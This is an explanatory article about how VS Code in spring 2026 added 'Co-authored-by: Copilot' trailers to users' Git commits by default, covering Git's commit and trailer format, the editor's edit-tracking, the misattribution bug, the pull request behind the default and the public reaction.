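# How VS Code credited Copilot as co-author of code that people wrote

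## Commits, co-author lines and the editor that added them

Visual Studio Code, or VS Code, is Microsoft's code editor, and GitHub Copilot is the AI assistant included with it. In April and May 2026, VS Code credited Copilot as co-author of work that programmers had done without Copilot's help. The editor added a line naming Copilot to the commit message, the description saved with each set of changes. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the line did not appear in the message box before the commit, so users had no chance to delete it. Microsoft introduced the feature on March 4, turned off by default. It turned the feature on by default in version 1.117 on April 22 and off again in version 1.119 on May 6.

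The false co-author lines went into the projects' history but broke no programs. That history is usually kept in Git, the software that programmers use to track every version of their code. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 97% of professional developers on the forum Stack Overflow use Git.

### What Git stores in a commit

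A commit is a saved set of changes in Git. Git's description of its own data model lists what every commit contains: the project's files as they stood at that moment, the ID of the commit before it (or of several, where lines of work merge), an author, a committer, a time for each of them, and a message. Here is an invented commit in roughly the form in which Git stores it, with the long IDs cut short:

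```
tree 5c1e0d
parent 9f27ab
author Priya Nair <priya@example.com> 1777046400 +0100
committer Tom Reed <tom@example.com> 1777050000 +0100

Fix date order in invoice export

The exporter swapped day and month for UK customers.

Co-authored-by: Ana Silva <ana@example.com>
```

The "tree" line points to the files and the "parent" line to the previous commit. The long numbers are times, in seconds since the start of 1970.

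Priya Nair is the author because she wrote the change, and Tom Reed is the committer because he added it to the project. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* explains the distinction with a similar example, in which an outsider sends in a patch, a core member applies it, and both get credit. The Linux kernel works this way, since its developers discuss changes by e-mail and only a few can make commits. In most other projects the author and committer are the same person, and `git log`, the ordinary command for reading the history, shows only the author.

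Git takes both names from settings on the user's own computer, where anyone can enter any name and e-mail address. People conventionally use a personal name, but according to Git's manual for the commit command, Git does not enforce any particular form and the name has no effect on authentication.

In a commit, everything below the first blank line is the message, which is free text. Git treats the message's opening lines, up to the next blank line, as a title. Programmers use the rest for whatever they think a later reader will need, usually the reason for the change.

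Git does not record how the code in a commit was written. It stores the files in each version and works out the difference between versions only when someone asks to see it. A function typed by a person would be identical in the record to the same function generated by an AI model. Anyone who wants to note who or what helped therefore has to write it down, usually in the commit message.

The message is also hard to correct later. Git computes each commit's ID from the commit's contents, including the message, and never alters a commit after creating it. "Amending" a commit creates a new one with a new ID and the same parent. This takes a few seconds for the latest commit, but replacing an older one means replacing all the commits that follow it, because each commit contains its parent's ID.

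### The co-author trailer

The last line of the example is a trailer, a line of the form "Name: value" at the end of a commit message. Trailers look like e-mail headers, and programs can read them as easily as people can. According to Git's manual page on trailers, Git looks for a group of lines at the end of the message with a blank line above it. Git treats the group as trailers if every line has the form of a trailer, or if at least a quarter of the lines do and at least one is of a kind that Git generates itself or that the user has configured. The same page describes a command that adds trailers to a message and extracts them from it.

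"Signed-off-by", which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit their code, is by far the most common trailer in Git's own history. In *Minor improvements to CodingGuidelines and SubmittingPatches*, Josh Soref counted 95,313 uses of it and 145 of "Co-authored-by". That was enough for Soref to propose adding the co-author trailer to the project's guide for contributors, along with other trailers used more than a hundred times.

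The co-author trailer exists because people program together and a commit has room for only one author. In pair programming, two people work on the same code at the same time, and in mob programming, a whole group does. The author field names whoever makes the commit and leaves out everyone else. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts code for many projects, adopted the trailer to fix this. GitHub's *Commit together with co-authors* presented it as a tool for developers who write code together, alongside a feature that let several people type in one text editor at once.

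SSW, a software consultancy, recommends the trailer for the same purpose and lists tools that help with it. One of them, Microsoft's Visual Studio Live Share, automatically adds the lines for everyone in a shared editing session. Being in a session is only a rough sign of authorship, but each person credited chose to join.

Git's own developers define the term more narrowly. In Git's *SubmittingPatches*, "Co-authored-by" means that people exchanged drafts of a patch before submitting it, and a separate trailer, "Helped-by", credits someone who suggested ideas without supplying the exact changes. By that standard, an assistant that finished a word at the cursor would probably not count as a co-author. Other projects can read the line more loosely, and GitHub's instructions set no minimum contribution.

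GitHub uses the trailer to credit each co-author in the pull request (a proposed change to a code base, which others review and then merge or refuse) and in the contribution graph (the calendar of activity on a user's profile). GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization* explains that the trailer needs an e-mail address from the co-author's GitHub account for this to work. Since version 1.110, VS Code has also shown co-authors' names in the box that appears when a programmer rests the pointer on a line of code to see which commit last changed it. But the trailer applies to the whole commit and does not show which lines the co-author wrote.

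Git does not check whether any of this is true. It can pick out trailers of every kind, but it has no built-in support for co-authors, as scivision.dev's *Git trailer commit multiple authors* points out. The co-author trailer is a convention that GitHub, GitLab and others have accepted. GitHub's instructions tell users to ask their co-authors which email address they would like to appear, but include no step in which the co-author confirms having written anything.

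The author field is hardly more secure. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that the site links a commit to a user by comparing the email address in the commit with the addresses on its accounts. Holtgrave and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this to make commits appear under another person's name. The standard defence is to sign commits cryptographically, but in about 26 million commits from some 50,000 widely used open-source projects, the researchers found that 95.4% of users had never signed one.

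Their measurements cover authors, and signing commits would do even less to verify co-authors. According to ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy*, a signature covers only the committer. GitHub marks a signed commit as "Partially verified" if it names a co-author who has asked the site to flag unsigned work under their name. If the co-author hasn't asked for this, readers get no such warning.

People have reasonably trusted co-author lines because the person who types a co-author's name normally knows who worked on the code. With VS Code's feature, the editor added the name instead.

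### VS Code, its Git extension and Copilot

VS Code is an open-source editor. Many of its features come from extensions, which are add-ons that users install or Microsoft ships with the program. The Git extension comes with VS Code and lets programmers review changes in a side panel, type a message and commit with a click instead of typing Git commands in a terminal.

This extension also contains the setting behind the incident, `git.addAICoAuthor`. heise online's *WTF* directed readers to it under Settings, Extensions, Git, where it is labelled "Add AI Co Author". The release notes that introduced it, Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), describe it as applying only to commits that users make from within the editor. A programmer who wrote code in VS Code but committed it from the command line would therefore get no Copilot trailer, whatever the setting.

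Copilot supplies code in three main ways, and the programmer's own share of the work varies enormously between them.

The oldest form of Copilot assistance is inline completion. As the user types, Copilot suggests a continuation in grey "ghost text" at the cursor, anything from the rest of a word to a whole function. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, and continuing to type dismisses it. Someone who accepts a few of these in an afternoon may barely remember doing so.

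With next edit suggestions, Copilot predicts the user's next change and offers it where it belongs, which may not be at the cursor. If a programmer adds a parameter to a function, for instance, Copilot might suggest updating a line that calls the function. At first these suggestions stayed close to the cursor, but by version 1.110 they could appear anywhere in the open file.

With chat and agents, the user describes a task in words. In chat, Copilot may just answer a question, while an agent searches the project, edits files, runs commands and tries again when something fails. GitHub (2026) reported that by spring 2026, agents in VS Code could read from and write to any open terminal and operate web pages in the editor's built-in browser to check their own changes. An agent can write an entire feature while the programmer does little more than review it.

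All of this can lead to the same trailer, which records a name and an email address but not how much Copilot contributed. Besides `off`, the setting has two values: `chatAndAgent`, which credits Copilot for code from chat or agents, and `all`, which also credits it for inline completions. Neither of these is supposed to credit Copilot for help that adds no code to a project, such as explaining a function or drafting a commit message.

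Until April 2026, new users of VS Code had to install an extension to get Copilot's chat and agents. Version 1.116, released on April 15, made GitHub Copilot Chat a built-in extension that provided chat, inline suggestions and agents (Visual Studio Code, 2026). Existing users saw no change, and anyone could still disable the AI features with the `chat.disableAIFeatures` setting. But having Copilot installed no longer showed that a user had wanted it. One week later, version 1.117 began crediting Copilot by default.

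### Why a default matters

A default is the value a setting has for users who have not chosen one. VS Code stores a user's choices in a file called `settings.json`. If that file has a line for `git.addAICoAuthor`, the editor uses the value there. Otherwise, it uses the value Microsoft built into the release. If Microsoft changes the built-in value, the editor's behaviour changes only for users without that line, as soon as they update. New versions came out weekly in this period.

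Opt-in features stay off until the user turns them on, while opt-out features stay on until the user turns them off. The Copilot credit was opt-in in version 1.110, so few people would have had a reason to write `off` in their settings file. A user who had read about the feature in March, disliked it and left it alone therefore got the new value in April, as did a user who had never heard of it.

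The co-author setting adds its lines to commits, which Git does not alter afterwards and which programmers share with others. Turning it off prevents new false credits but does not remove those already in the history. Most changes to software defaults have little effect. Version 1.116, for example, turned on notifications by default that tell an agent when a command in a background terminal has finished, and a user who turns them off has nothing left to correct.

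It was also unclear which setting to use. It's FOSS relayed reports from developers who had set `chat.disableAIFeatures`, and could fairly assume that no AI feature was still running, but still found Copilot in their commits. The new default alone should not have produced those lines, since even `all` is meant to credit only AI-generated code, but the editor's test for such code was faulty.

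## How VS Code decided that Copilot had helped

Git does not record how code was written, so VS Code had to collect that information during editing and keep it until the commit. The editor tracked where changes came from, and the Git extension turned the result into a line of text. Microsoft later admitted mistakes in this process, but some of the credits that angered users resulted from VS Code working exactly as documented.

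### From an edit to a trailer

The text in an open file can change because a programmer types, pastes, accepts a completion or runs a formatting tool, or because an agent rewrites the whole file. VS Code can tell these changes apart because it labels them as they occur. Microsoft's interface for extension developers defines a "detailed reason" for a change, which consists of a source, such as `inline-completion`, `chat-edit` or `extension`, and some metadata. The metadata can hold any further details relevant to that kind of change.

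The interface is "proposed", and only extensions that specifically enable it receive the labels. Microsoft added the tracking behind it to the editor's code in *Implements edit source tracking through proposed API*, before the co-author setting existed.

Suppose Priya Nair, the programmer in the invented commit above, is fixing the date order in her invoice exporter. She types half a line, Copilot suggests the rest in grey, and she presses Tab to accept it. VS Code labels the accepted text `inline-completion`. Later she asks Copilot's chat for a function that checks dates, and VS Code labels that function `chat-edit`, but it gives neither label to the code she types herself.

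Each label belongs to a single change, and Priya may not commit until the next day, so the editor also needs a running record. Penligent's *VS Code Copilot Co-Author*, a blog post for security teams, identifies the component that tracked AI contributions as `AiContributionFeature`. This component probably relied on the same labels, since they already separated completions from chat edits, and the setting depends on that distinction.

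Priya now writes a message in the side panel and clicks to commit. A function called `appendAICoAuthorTrailer`, in the Git extension's file `repository.ts`, looks up `git.addAICoAuthor`. If Priya has not chosen a value, the function uses the default, which Microsoft keeps in two places: the extension's list of settings, and the code itself, as a fallback for when that list has not loaded (in some tests, for example). With the value `off`, the message stays as Priya wrote it. With either of the other values, if the tracking has found a contribution of the right kind, the function adds this line at the end:

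```
Co-authored-by: Copilot <copilot@github.com>
```

Git stores it all as one message, so the commit doesn't show that the editor wrote the last line and Priya wrote the rest.

None of this happens if Priya commits from another Git program or from the command line, apparently including the terminal inside the editor. One programmer who always commits from that terminal said on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that they would have avoided the problem as a result.

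The feature could also fail to credit Copilot for code it did write. If Copilot's agent wrote Priya's entire exporter and she committed it from a terminal, the feature would add no credit. So even with perfect tracking, a missing trailer would not have shown that a person wrote the code.

### The three values

The release notes for Visual Studio Code 1.110 define `chatAndAgent` as covering code from chat or agents, and `all` as covering any AI-generated code, including inline completions. Neither definition sets a minimum, so a single line from chat under `chatAndAgent`, or a single accepted character under `all`, is enough for Copilot to be credited.

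As worded, `all` covers AI-generated code in general, but the line that the editor adds names Copilot. VS Code accepts extensions from other companies, including rival AI assistants. Under a literal reading, the editor would credit Copilot for a competitor's completion. Microsoft evidently did not intend this, since it later described crediting other completions to Copilot as a bug.

The table below applies the three values to four small commits, all made from inside VS Code. The middle columns show the intended result. The last column shows what users or Microsoft reported under `all`, the default in version 1.117 and the subject of most of the detailed reports.

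| Commit | `off` | `chatAndAgent` | `all` | Reported under `all` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by hand, with no completions | No trailer | No trailer | No trailer | No trailer in the one direct test, though some users said they got one |
| Typed by hand, except for one comma accepted from Copilot | No trailer | No trailer | Trailer | Trailer |
| Typed by hand, except for one completion from another source | No trailer | No trailer | No trailer | Trailer, by Microsoft's account |
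| One function written by Copilot Chat | No trailer | Trailer | Trailer | No test described |

I found much less about the other two values, `off` and `chatAndAgent`. Users recommended `off` to each other as the fix, and nobody in the early Hacker News discussion reported that it had failed. heise online checked version 1.118 and found that `chatAndAgent` was the default, but its article describes no test commits.

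With `chat.disableAIFeatures` turned on, every cell in the table should read "No trailer".

If `all` had worked correctly, the case in the second row would still have annoyed people, but the case in the third would never have happened. The change of default exposed far more users to both. Press reports often treated the incident as one problem. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, for example, blamed the change of default for credits that appeared when Copilot had not helped at all.

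### Completions from other sources

Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft engineer who had approved the new default, was the first to admit a fault. sk's *Microsoft Apologizes for Enabling AI Co-Author by Default in VS Code* reproduces his apology on Hacker News, which said that the feature should not report changes that AI had not made. Reinhardt's *VS Code shipped 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' on every commit by default* quotes him making the same point in the GitHub discussion of the change and adding that the feature had needed more tests before anyone changed its default.

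In a later, more specific statement, Microsoft said a bug had "attributed non-Copilot code completions to Copilot". Commenters quoted the statement in extesy's Hacker News thread *Update on "Co-authored-by: Copilot" in commit messages*.

That phrase could cover both a suggestion from another company's AI assistant and the ordinary completion list that code editors offered long before they had AI. If Priya types `inv`, the editor can suggest `invoiceDate` simply because that name already exists in her program. Programmers accept such suggestions constantly and would not think of them as help from anyone.

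Vasyura's earlier wording suggests that the bug affected more than completions from rival assistants. A completion from another AI tool is still a change made by AI, so "not done by AI" would be an odd description of it. If ordinary completions counted too, a programmer who had never used an AI tool could easily have received a Copilot credit. Neither statement is explicit about this, however.

The mistake could have come from relying on the labels on edits. The label `inline-completion` indicates how text entered the file, but not which program supplied it. Any record of the supplier would have to be in the metadata. A check that treated every edit with that label as Copilot's work would credit Copilot for other companies' inline completions. This is an inference from the design of the interface, and other mistakes could have had the same effect.

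It is also unclear whether Microsoft knew about the bug before release. Microsoft said in its statement that testing had not found it. A Hacker News commenter, cube00, compared this with a remark from two days earlier, "We did catch it internally in testing". Both statements can be true only if "it" meant something other than this bug. sk took the earlier remark to mean that internal testers had caught problems with the feature more generally, which would resolve the contradiction but not identify the problems.

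### Credits with the AI features turned off

bpasero, a member of the VS Code team, had described `chat.disableAIFeatures` on Hacker News as the one setting for opting out of the editor's AI features. The same comment conceded that a new AI feature might occasionally slip in without respecting the setting, and asked users to report any that did. So the setting works only if each new feature obeys it.

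The co-author feature added the credit even when `chat.disableAIFeatures` was on. A user called ringoz wrote in the GitHub discussion that they had the setting on and weren't using Copilot, yet the credit still went into their commits. Another contributor with the same setting said the credit appeared in most of theirs. On Hacker News, someone had recommended the setting as the way to stop all of Copilot's intrusions, adding that they hoped it covered everything.

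According to Penligent's summary, Microsoft eventually stopped `AiContributionFeature` from starting when the AI features were disabled or hidden, and made the Git extension skip the trailer when `chat.disableAIFeatures` was on. Presumably neither component had checked the setting before.

But ignoring the setting cannot explain these credits alone. With Copilot disabled, Copilot supplies no new completions, so a tracker that recognised its work correctly would normally have found nothing to report, even if it was running when it should not have been. For ringoz to get a trailer, the editor must have both kept tracking and mistaken something else for Copilot's work. (One exception would be code that a user accepted from Copilot before turning it off and committed afterwards. That might account for a commit or two, but hardly for most of someone's commits.)

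The bug with other completions explains how Copilot could be credited even when a programmer had switched it off, since they could still use a rival assistant or the ordinary completion list. The contributor also found the line in "most" commits, which fits this explanation better than VS Code simply adding it to every commit.

### Credit for a comma

Many complaints involved no malfunction. A user called adithyassekhar began a Hacker News discussion, *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, by saying that they did not use Copilot and had written the code themselves. They suspected that using the editor's source control panel was enough to trigger the credit.

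After another user tested this, adithyassekhar looked again and found the real cause. They had pressed Tab to accept the editor's suggested fix for a typo in a changelog, the file that lists what is new in each version. According to adithyassekhar, completing a single word or even adding one comma this way was enough to add the trailer. Another user, dhimmel, got the trailer after autocomplete renamed one variable.

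These were not false credits in the strict sense, because Copilot did supply the text. They are what `all` promises. (The changelog is a marginal case, since the release notes speak of code and a changelog is prose, but the editor apparently made no such distinction.)

Users objected to the rule itself. dhimmel pointed out that many projects run tools that automatically reformat or correct code before each commit, and that by the same logic all of these should be credited as co-authors. A formatter may alter hundreds of lines in a commit, but nobody regards it as an author, because it makes no decisions about what the program should do. `all` treats an accepted comma the same as an accepted function, though the comma involves no more judgement than formatting does and the function might involve a great deal.

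The broad rule is easy to state and avoids an arbitrary minimum size. It also counts small completions, which matter to someone who wants to know whether any AI-generated text entered a project. But "co-authored" is a poor label for this, since readers will take it as a claim about who wrote the code. Penligent raises the case of a developer who accepts one line and then heavily rewrites it. That developer could reasonably deny that Copilot co-wrote the commit, even though the editor had correctly detected a completion.

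`chatAndAgent` would have avoided all of these cases because it ignores inline completions. It would still have credited Copilot for a one-line answer from chat, but a programmer who types a request into chat at least knows they asked for help.

### A line missing from the message box

Users also objected that the message box did not show the credit before they committed. Priya could check her message, click to commit, and end up with a credit in it that she had never seen. This happened whether or not the credit was accurate.

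The Git extension probably added the co-author line after the user clicked to commit and before Git created the commit. It's FOSS wrote that the editor added the line after the commit was final, which cannot be literally true because Git never alters a finished commit. Either way, users could see the line only once it was already in the history.

It's FOSS also describes a developer who asked Copilot to draft a commit message, replaced the draft with their own words, and still found Copilot named as co-author. The developer had good reason to be confused, because they had removed the only text they knew came from Copilot.

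In the Hacker News discussion, a user called bcye found that having Copilot generate a commit message did not trigger the trailer. So VS Code probably added the trailer because it had attributed something in the changed files to Copilot, rightly or wrongly, and not because Copilot had drafted the message.

Something similar may have happened to the users in heise online's report, who deleted the Copilot line from their messages by hand but found it there again after publishing. Editing the message could not change the record VS Code used to credit Copilot. To remove the line permanently, they had to change the setting or commit another way.

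Once the commit existed, anyone who ran `git log` would see the line, and the programmer could still amend the commit before sharing it. But people rarely reread a message they have just written. adithyassekhar noticed the line only after opening a pull request, when colleagues could see it too.

Showing the trailer in the message box would have prevented much of the trouble. Users would have caught the false credits at the first commit and could have deleted the trivial ones. Neither of Vasyura's two early lists of fixes included this change. Both concerned when the editor should add the trailer.

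### Whether purely typed commits got the credit

The most serious accusation was that VS Code credited Copilot for commits whose code a person had typed without accepting any suggestions. Reinhardt makes this accusation directly, saying that `all` added the trailer to every commit without checking whether AI was involved. sk also reports trailers on entirely handwritten code and attributes them to a bug in how the editor detected changes.

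Reinhardt's description of `all` is wrong. The release notes limit `all` to AI-generated code, and in bcye's test, commits got no trailer when autocomplete was off, or on but not used. VS Code was therefore checking for something, even if the result was sometimes wrong.

The test doesn't prove that VS Code could never credit Copilot for a commit of hand-typed code. One person ran it and did not say how many commits they tried, and it did not cover `chat.disableAIFeatures` or completions from other assistants. It could easily have missed a fault that appeared only with certain extensions or under certain conditions.

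The users who reported the opposite are hard to assess for another reason. ringoz said that they were not using Copilot, but did not say whether they had accepted any completions. Few people would think to mention the ordinary completion list because it is so familiar, and Microsoft's bug may have counted its suggestions. Users' memories can also be unreliable. adithyassekhar "could have sworn" that the trailer had appeared without autocomplete, but then found the Tab press that caused it.

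VS Code credited Copilot for commits to which Copilot had contributed nothing, as Microsoft admitted. It probably did not credit Copilot for commits typed without any completions. None of these reports includes a repeatable example of that, and the known bug is enough to explain the complaints. To test this properly, someone would need to start with a fresh installation of version 1.117, turn off every source of completions, and make a series of typed commits, then turn the sources on one at a time until a trailer appeared.

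## How crediting Copilot became the default

Microsoft changed the default value of `git.addAICoAuthor` in three consecutive weekly releases of VS Code.

| Version | Release date (2026) | Default | Change merged | In the release notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | March 4 | `off` | New setting | Introduced, with its default |
| 1.117 | April 22 | `all` | April 16 | Nothing |
| 1.118 | April 29 | `chatAndAgent` | April 27 | A short section, outside the highlights |
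| 1.119 | May 6 | `off` | May 3 | Nothing |

A version's release date is only the day Microsoft starts distributing it. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026) and *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026) both carry a notice that the release is rolling out gradually and that users can get it at once by checking for updates manually. Two colleagues could therefore have had different defaults on the same day in late April. Someone who went straight from 1.116 to 1.118 never had `all` as the default, while someone who stayed on 1.117 kept it after Microsoft had withdrawn it. Git doesn't record which version of the editor made a commit, so the commit's date alone doesn't show which default applied.

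Users of Insiders, the nightly test build, probably had `all` as the default before April 22. Microsoft puts changes into that build as soon as they are available, and this one was in the code by April 16.

Version 1.110 introduced the setting with `off` listed as the default, and Microsoft did not change the default until six weeks later. For people using the ordinary release who had not turned the feature on themselves, false credits began with 1.117, although The Register and others dated them to 1.110. The detection fault may already have existed in March, in which case people who had turned the feature on could have received false credits from the start. Anyone who searches a project's history from March 4 will include seven weeks in which a Copilot trailer most likely came from a user who had asked for it, or from some other tool.

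### Pull request #310226

Pull request #310226, "Enabling ai co author by default", switched the default to `all`. Arthur, in *VS Code Now Credits Copilot on Every Commit by Default*, says it was opened on April 15. It's FOSS reports that Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, submitted it and that Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team reviewed and merged it on April 16.

The first version of the pull request only changed `off` to `all` in `package.json`, where the Git extension lists its settings. GitHub's automated reviewer, a form of Copilot, then flagged that the fallback in `repository.ts` still used `off`. Its comment described the two values as "out of sync" and warned of "unexpected behavior". According to Penligent, a later commit in the same pull request also set the fallback to `all`.

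This comment was about two values that ought to match, not about whether users wanted the credit or whether the detection worked. Microsoft acted on it, and as a result the credit applied in slightly more situations than before. Several writers have made too much of the comment. sk, for example, presents it as an ignored warning about the risks of the change.

The mismatch can't explain why commits credited Copilot whether or not it had helped, although Arthur treats it as the best available explanation. In an ordinary session the list of settings loads and the fallback is never used. When the fallback was used, its value of `off` could only have kept the trailer out. Arthur also describes the pull request as still open, in a post that cites reactions from early May, more than two weeks after the merge.

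Vasyura has said publicly that he approved the change, which contradicts a summary on the technology news site Slashdot. The summary, *VS Code Update Added Copilot As Default Co-Author To Git Commits* (UnknowingFool, 2026), says a Microsoft employee pushed the change within eight hours "without review, notification, or documentation". The speed is plausible, given the dates, but the claim that there was no review is wrong. A fairer question is how much the review covered. Penligent's account of the pull request, the most detailed one, includes the automated comment and the correction that followed, but no discussion of whether programmers would want a line added to their commits.

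Reports also disagree about whether the pull request had a description, which normally explains a change to reviewers. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* says a principal engineer approved the change "without any description". EasyTool's *VS Code Copilot "Co-Authored-by" Commit Controversy* quotes a description, and heise online refers to the pull request's "overview".

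They are probably all looking at the same page. Penligent explains that the overview was a summary generated during the review, and the words that EasyTool quotes match it closely. So Webster most likely left the description blank, and software produced the text that others later took for it. (EasyTool is not a careful witness here. It dates the opening of the pull request to April 29, thirteen days after Vasyura merged it.)

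The distinction matters because a generated summary can restate what a change does, which anyone could work out from the code, but can't supply a reason the author never gave.

### What Microsoft told users

Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.117* (2026), the notes for the release that introduced the new default, does not mention that the editor would start adding a line to users' commits. The highlights are a way for companies to connect their own AI models, smoother display of chat answers, and some improvements to the terminal. The section on chat answers also gives the default values of three experimental settings, one of which controls whether new text fades, rises or slides into view.

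Microsoft announced the change a week later, with 1.118. Under the heading "Copilot added as a Git co-author by default", it wrote that VS Code "now" did this for chat and agent workflows, and that users could change the behaviour with `git.addAICoAuthor`. The three-sentence section leaves out the setting's values and the fact that the line would be missing from the message box.

The announcement also gave readers the wrong idea of what had changed. Version 1.118 reduced a credit that had started with 1.117 and had covered inline completions too, but Microsoft announced it as a new feature. Readers who had missed the previous week's controversy would conclude that the credit was starting with 1.118 and had always been limited to chat and agents.

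This caused some confusion in the Hacker News thread that adithyassekhar started about version 1.117. When adithyassekhar complained that Microsoft had not mentioned the change anywhere, another user answered that it was in "yesterday's release notes". Those notes were for 1.118 and described a narrower setting than the one adithyassekhar had run into. A third user, Someone1234, replied that the section was "buried". The highlights at the top of the page linked to the sections on remote control and codebase search, but not to the co-author section between them.

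It's FOSS wrote that Vasyura merged the change "without a release note or any kind of user-facing" notification. That is correct for 1.117, but there was a release note from April 29, although a poor one. Microsoft did not mention the default's return to `off` in its release notes for 1.119.

### What testing found

Microsoft said that testing had missed the detection fault, but Windows Central reported that the bug "was caught in testing but shipped anyway", citing confirmation from Vasyura in a separate comment.

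Windows Central does not quote the comment, but it is almost certainly Hacker News item 47994193. That item contains the line about catching "it" internally, which cube00 had contrasted with Microsoft's statement. Another commenter in extesy's thread, utopiah, said that whoever wrote Microsoft's statement also wrote the item. If so, the same person gave both accounts within a few days.

The line is an admission that testing caught something, but without a date or an explanation of what "it" was. The part about shipping anyway is Windows Central's interpretation, which utopiah shared.

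Microsoft merged the change from `all` to `chatAndAgent` on April 27, five days after the release of 1.117 and before adithyassekhar's complaint of about April 30. Somebody had evidently decided by then that `all` was too broad. That may be the problem internal testing caught. Staff could have noticed that Copilot was being credited for trivial completions, but missed the separate bug with other completions. This is a guess, and early complaints from users could just as well have prompted the change. Penligent says that Microsoft narrowed the default "after feedback", without saying whose.

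On balance, I would not repeat the claim that Microsoft knowingly released the bug. It rests on one ambiguous sentence, and Vasyura's apology suggests otherwise, since he regretted turning the feature on "without sufficient upfront validation". Only six days passed between the merge and the release, which left little time for validation.

### Why Microsoft changed it

In the same apology, which sk reproduces, Vasyura wrote that there had been "no ill intent by evil corporation", only a wish to support something that "some customers expect" of VS Code for AI-generated code. He added that many similar tools did the same, and coding agents such as Claude Code do credit themselves in commits.

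Some people want such a record. In extesy's thread, the user silverwind found it "definitely helpful" to know whether AI had assisted with a pull request, and also recommended naming the exact model. A commenter in adithyassekhar's thread wanted AI-written projects to be easy to tell apart from others. Penligent argues that security teams may need to find out after an incident which commits contained generated code and whether a person had reviewed them.

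GitHub was already promoting this idea in March, when its *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that commits by Copilot's cloud agent would link to the full log of the agent's work, so that reviewers could see why Copilot had made a change or trace it later for an audit. Commits by that agent name Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. A month later, a product manager at GitHub's parent company might have wanted something similar for code written in the editor.

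None of this explains why the credit had to be on by default. Customers who expected the feature had been able to turn it on since March. A team could presumably have turned it on for all its members through a project's shared VS Code settings file, which one user in adithyassekhar's thread recommended using to turn it off.

Arthur, who opposed the change, gave the best argument for the default. Developers forget to record that they used AI, or can't be bothered, so an opt-in credit will always miss a large share of AI-assisted work. A reasonably complete record therefore requires the credit to be on unless people object. I find this fairly persuasive for agents that write whole features. It is much weaker for the `all` setting, which added so many trivial credits that readers could no longer tell from the trailer whether Copilot had done anything significant.

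The Decoder reports that many users suspected Microsoft of padding Copilot's usage numbers. In an early copy of the main Hacker News thread on frontpage, a commenter called blaze33 guessed that somebody at Microsoft "probably" had a target for the percentage of commits co-authored by Copilot. A user in adithyassekhar's thread expected Microsoft to present the rising number as proof that people were still enthusiastic about AI.

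Others saw the line as advertising and compared it to "Sent from my iPhone". Such signatures have worked before. One commenter on frontpage recalled e-mail programs that grew very quickly by adding a line to users' messages, and another pointed out that the trick works best on people who don't know they are taking part. SwellJoe doubted it would work here. Many maintainers distrust AI-written code, so a Copilot credit could easily put people off the product.

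The circumstances look bad for Microsoft. Webster chose the broadest of the three values and gave no public reason at the time. Microsoft then released the change without telling anyone. Windows Central recounts that the company had faced a similar accusation earlier in the year, when people objected to what they saw as advertisements in GitHub pull requests and Microsoft called them a "coding agent tip". It is easy to see why a critic quoted in the same article could not believe the change was an accident.

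But the critics offered their theories as guesses, and none of them produced an internal target or an example of Microsoft citing the number of co-authored commits. Microsoft runs Copilot, so it presumably doesn't need commit messages to measure how much people use it. Trailers would be more useful for impressing outsiders, who can count them in public projects. But Microsoft narrowed the default to `chatAndAgent` after five days, which would be odd if it wanted as many trailers as possible.

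The false credits were probably an accident. A company that wanted credit for more commits would gain little from annoying users who had switched Copilot off, and bpasero had already acknowledged that this setting sometimes failed to disable new AI features. But the decision to credit Copilot by default was deliberate, and its motive may not have been innocent even if the bug was accidental.

The two explanations are also compatible. A product manager could sincerely believe that users expected the credit and also like seeing Copilot's name in more places. In extesy's thread, a commenter called zaptrem thought Microsoft wanted the free publicity that Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had been getting from their commit trailers, and that a bug then spread the credit too widely. This is another guess, but it fits Vasyura's remark about similar tools at least as well as customer demand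 does.

lightdot asked Vasyura directly what metric Microsoft had used to establish that users expected these lines in their commits. Microsoft does not appear to have answered. Vasyura's explanation was in any case that of the person who approved the change, and Webster, who proposed it, seems not to have explained it in public. Under Microsoft's later statement on GitHub, people were still asking why the default had changed.

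## How users found the credits and what Microsoft changed

The Copilot trailer was easy to miss because VS Code added it after the programmer had finished writing the commit message. Users began to find it in late April, often when they opened a commit or pull request for some other reason. Microsoft released a correction to users on May 6, two weeks after it had released the new default.

### From a few complaints to a crowd

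It's FOSS links to early reports that users posted on GitHub. Some people commented on pull request #310226, which had set the default to `all`, and one developer asked in GitHub's community forum about a credit they could not explain.

The first report with a fairly clear date is adithyassekhar's Hacker News post about version 1.117, from about April 30. The post, a "Tell HN" in which a user shares news in their own words, had 94 points (roughly, readers' votes) by May 3. One commenter, dickeeT, thought that most people wouldn't care, and that Microsoft would consider the default a success because most users wouldn't change it.

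That prediction held for about two days. On May 2, a user called indrora posted a link to pull request #310226 under the title "VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage". The thread had 330 points two hours later, according to a copy on frontpage.

The title probably made a difference, because indrora used it to accuse the editor of crediting Copilot for work it had no part in, whereas adithyassekhar had ended up complaining about a comma. The link also went straight to the change, where readers could see who had proposed and approved it.

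| Discussion | When counted (2026) | Points | Comments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell HN" post on 1.117 | May 3 | 94 | Not given | adithyassekhar |
| Thread on pull request #310226 | May 2, after two hours | 330 | 152 | frontpage |
| The same thread | May 4 | 1,458 | 805 | EasyTool |
| The same thread | Undated | 1,499 | 840 | Reinhardt |
| Thread on Microsoft's statement | May 6, after one hour | 50 | 13 | extesy |

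Points show how much interest a thread attracted, but they are weak evidence of what readers thought. When the large thread had nearly five hundred comments, AI Beat (2026) described most of them as unfavourable.

Some users thought the anger was selective. flipthefrog pointed out on frontpage that Claude had been adding its name to commits "forever". tomjakubowski replied that Claude Code had never done so in VS Code when they hadn't used it. awesome_dude was happy for an AI to get credit for commits it had worked on, and objected only to false credit.

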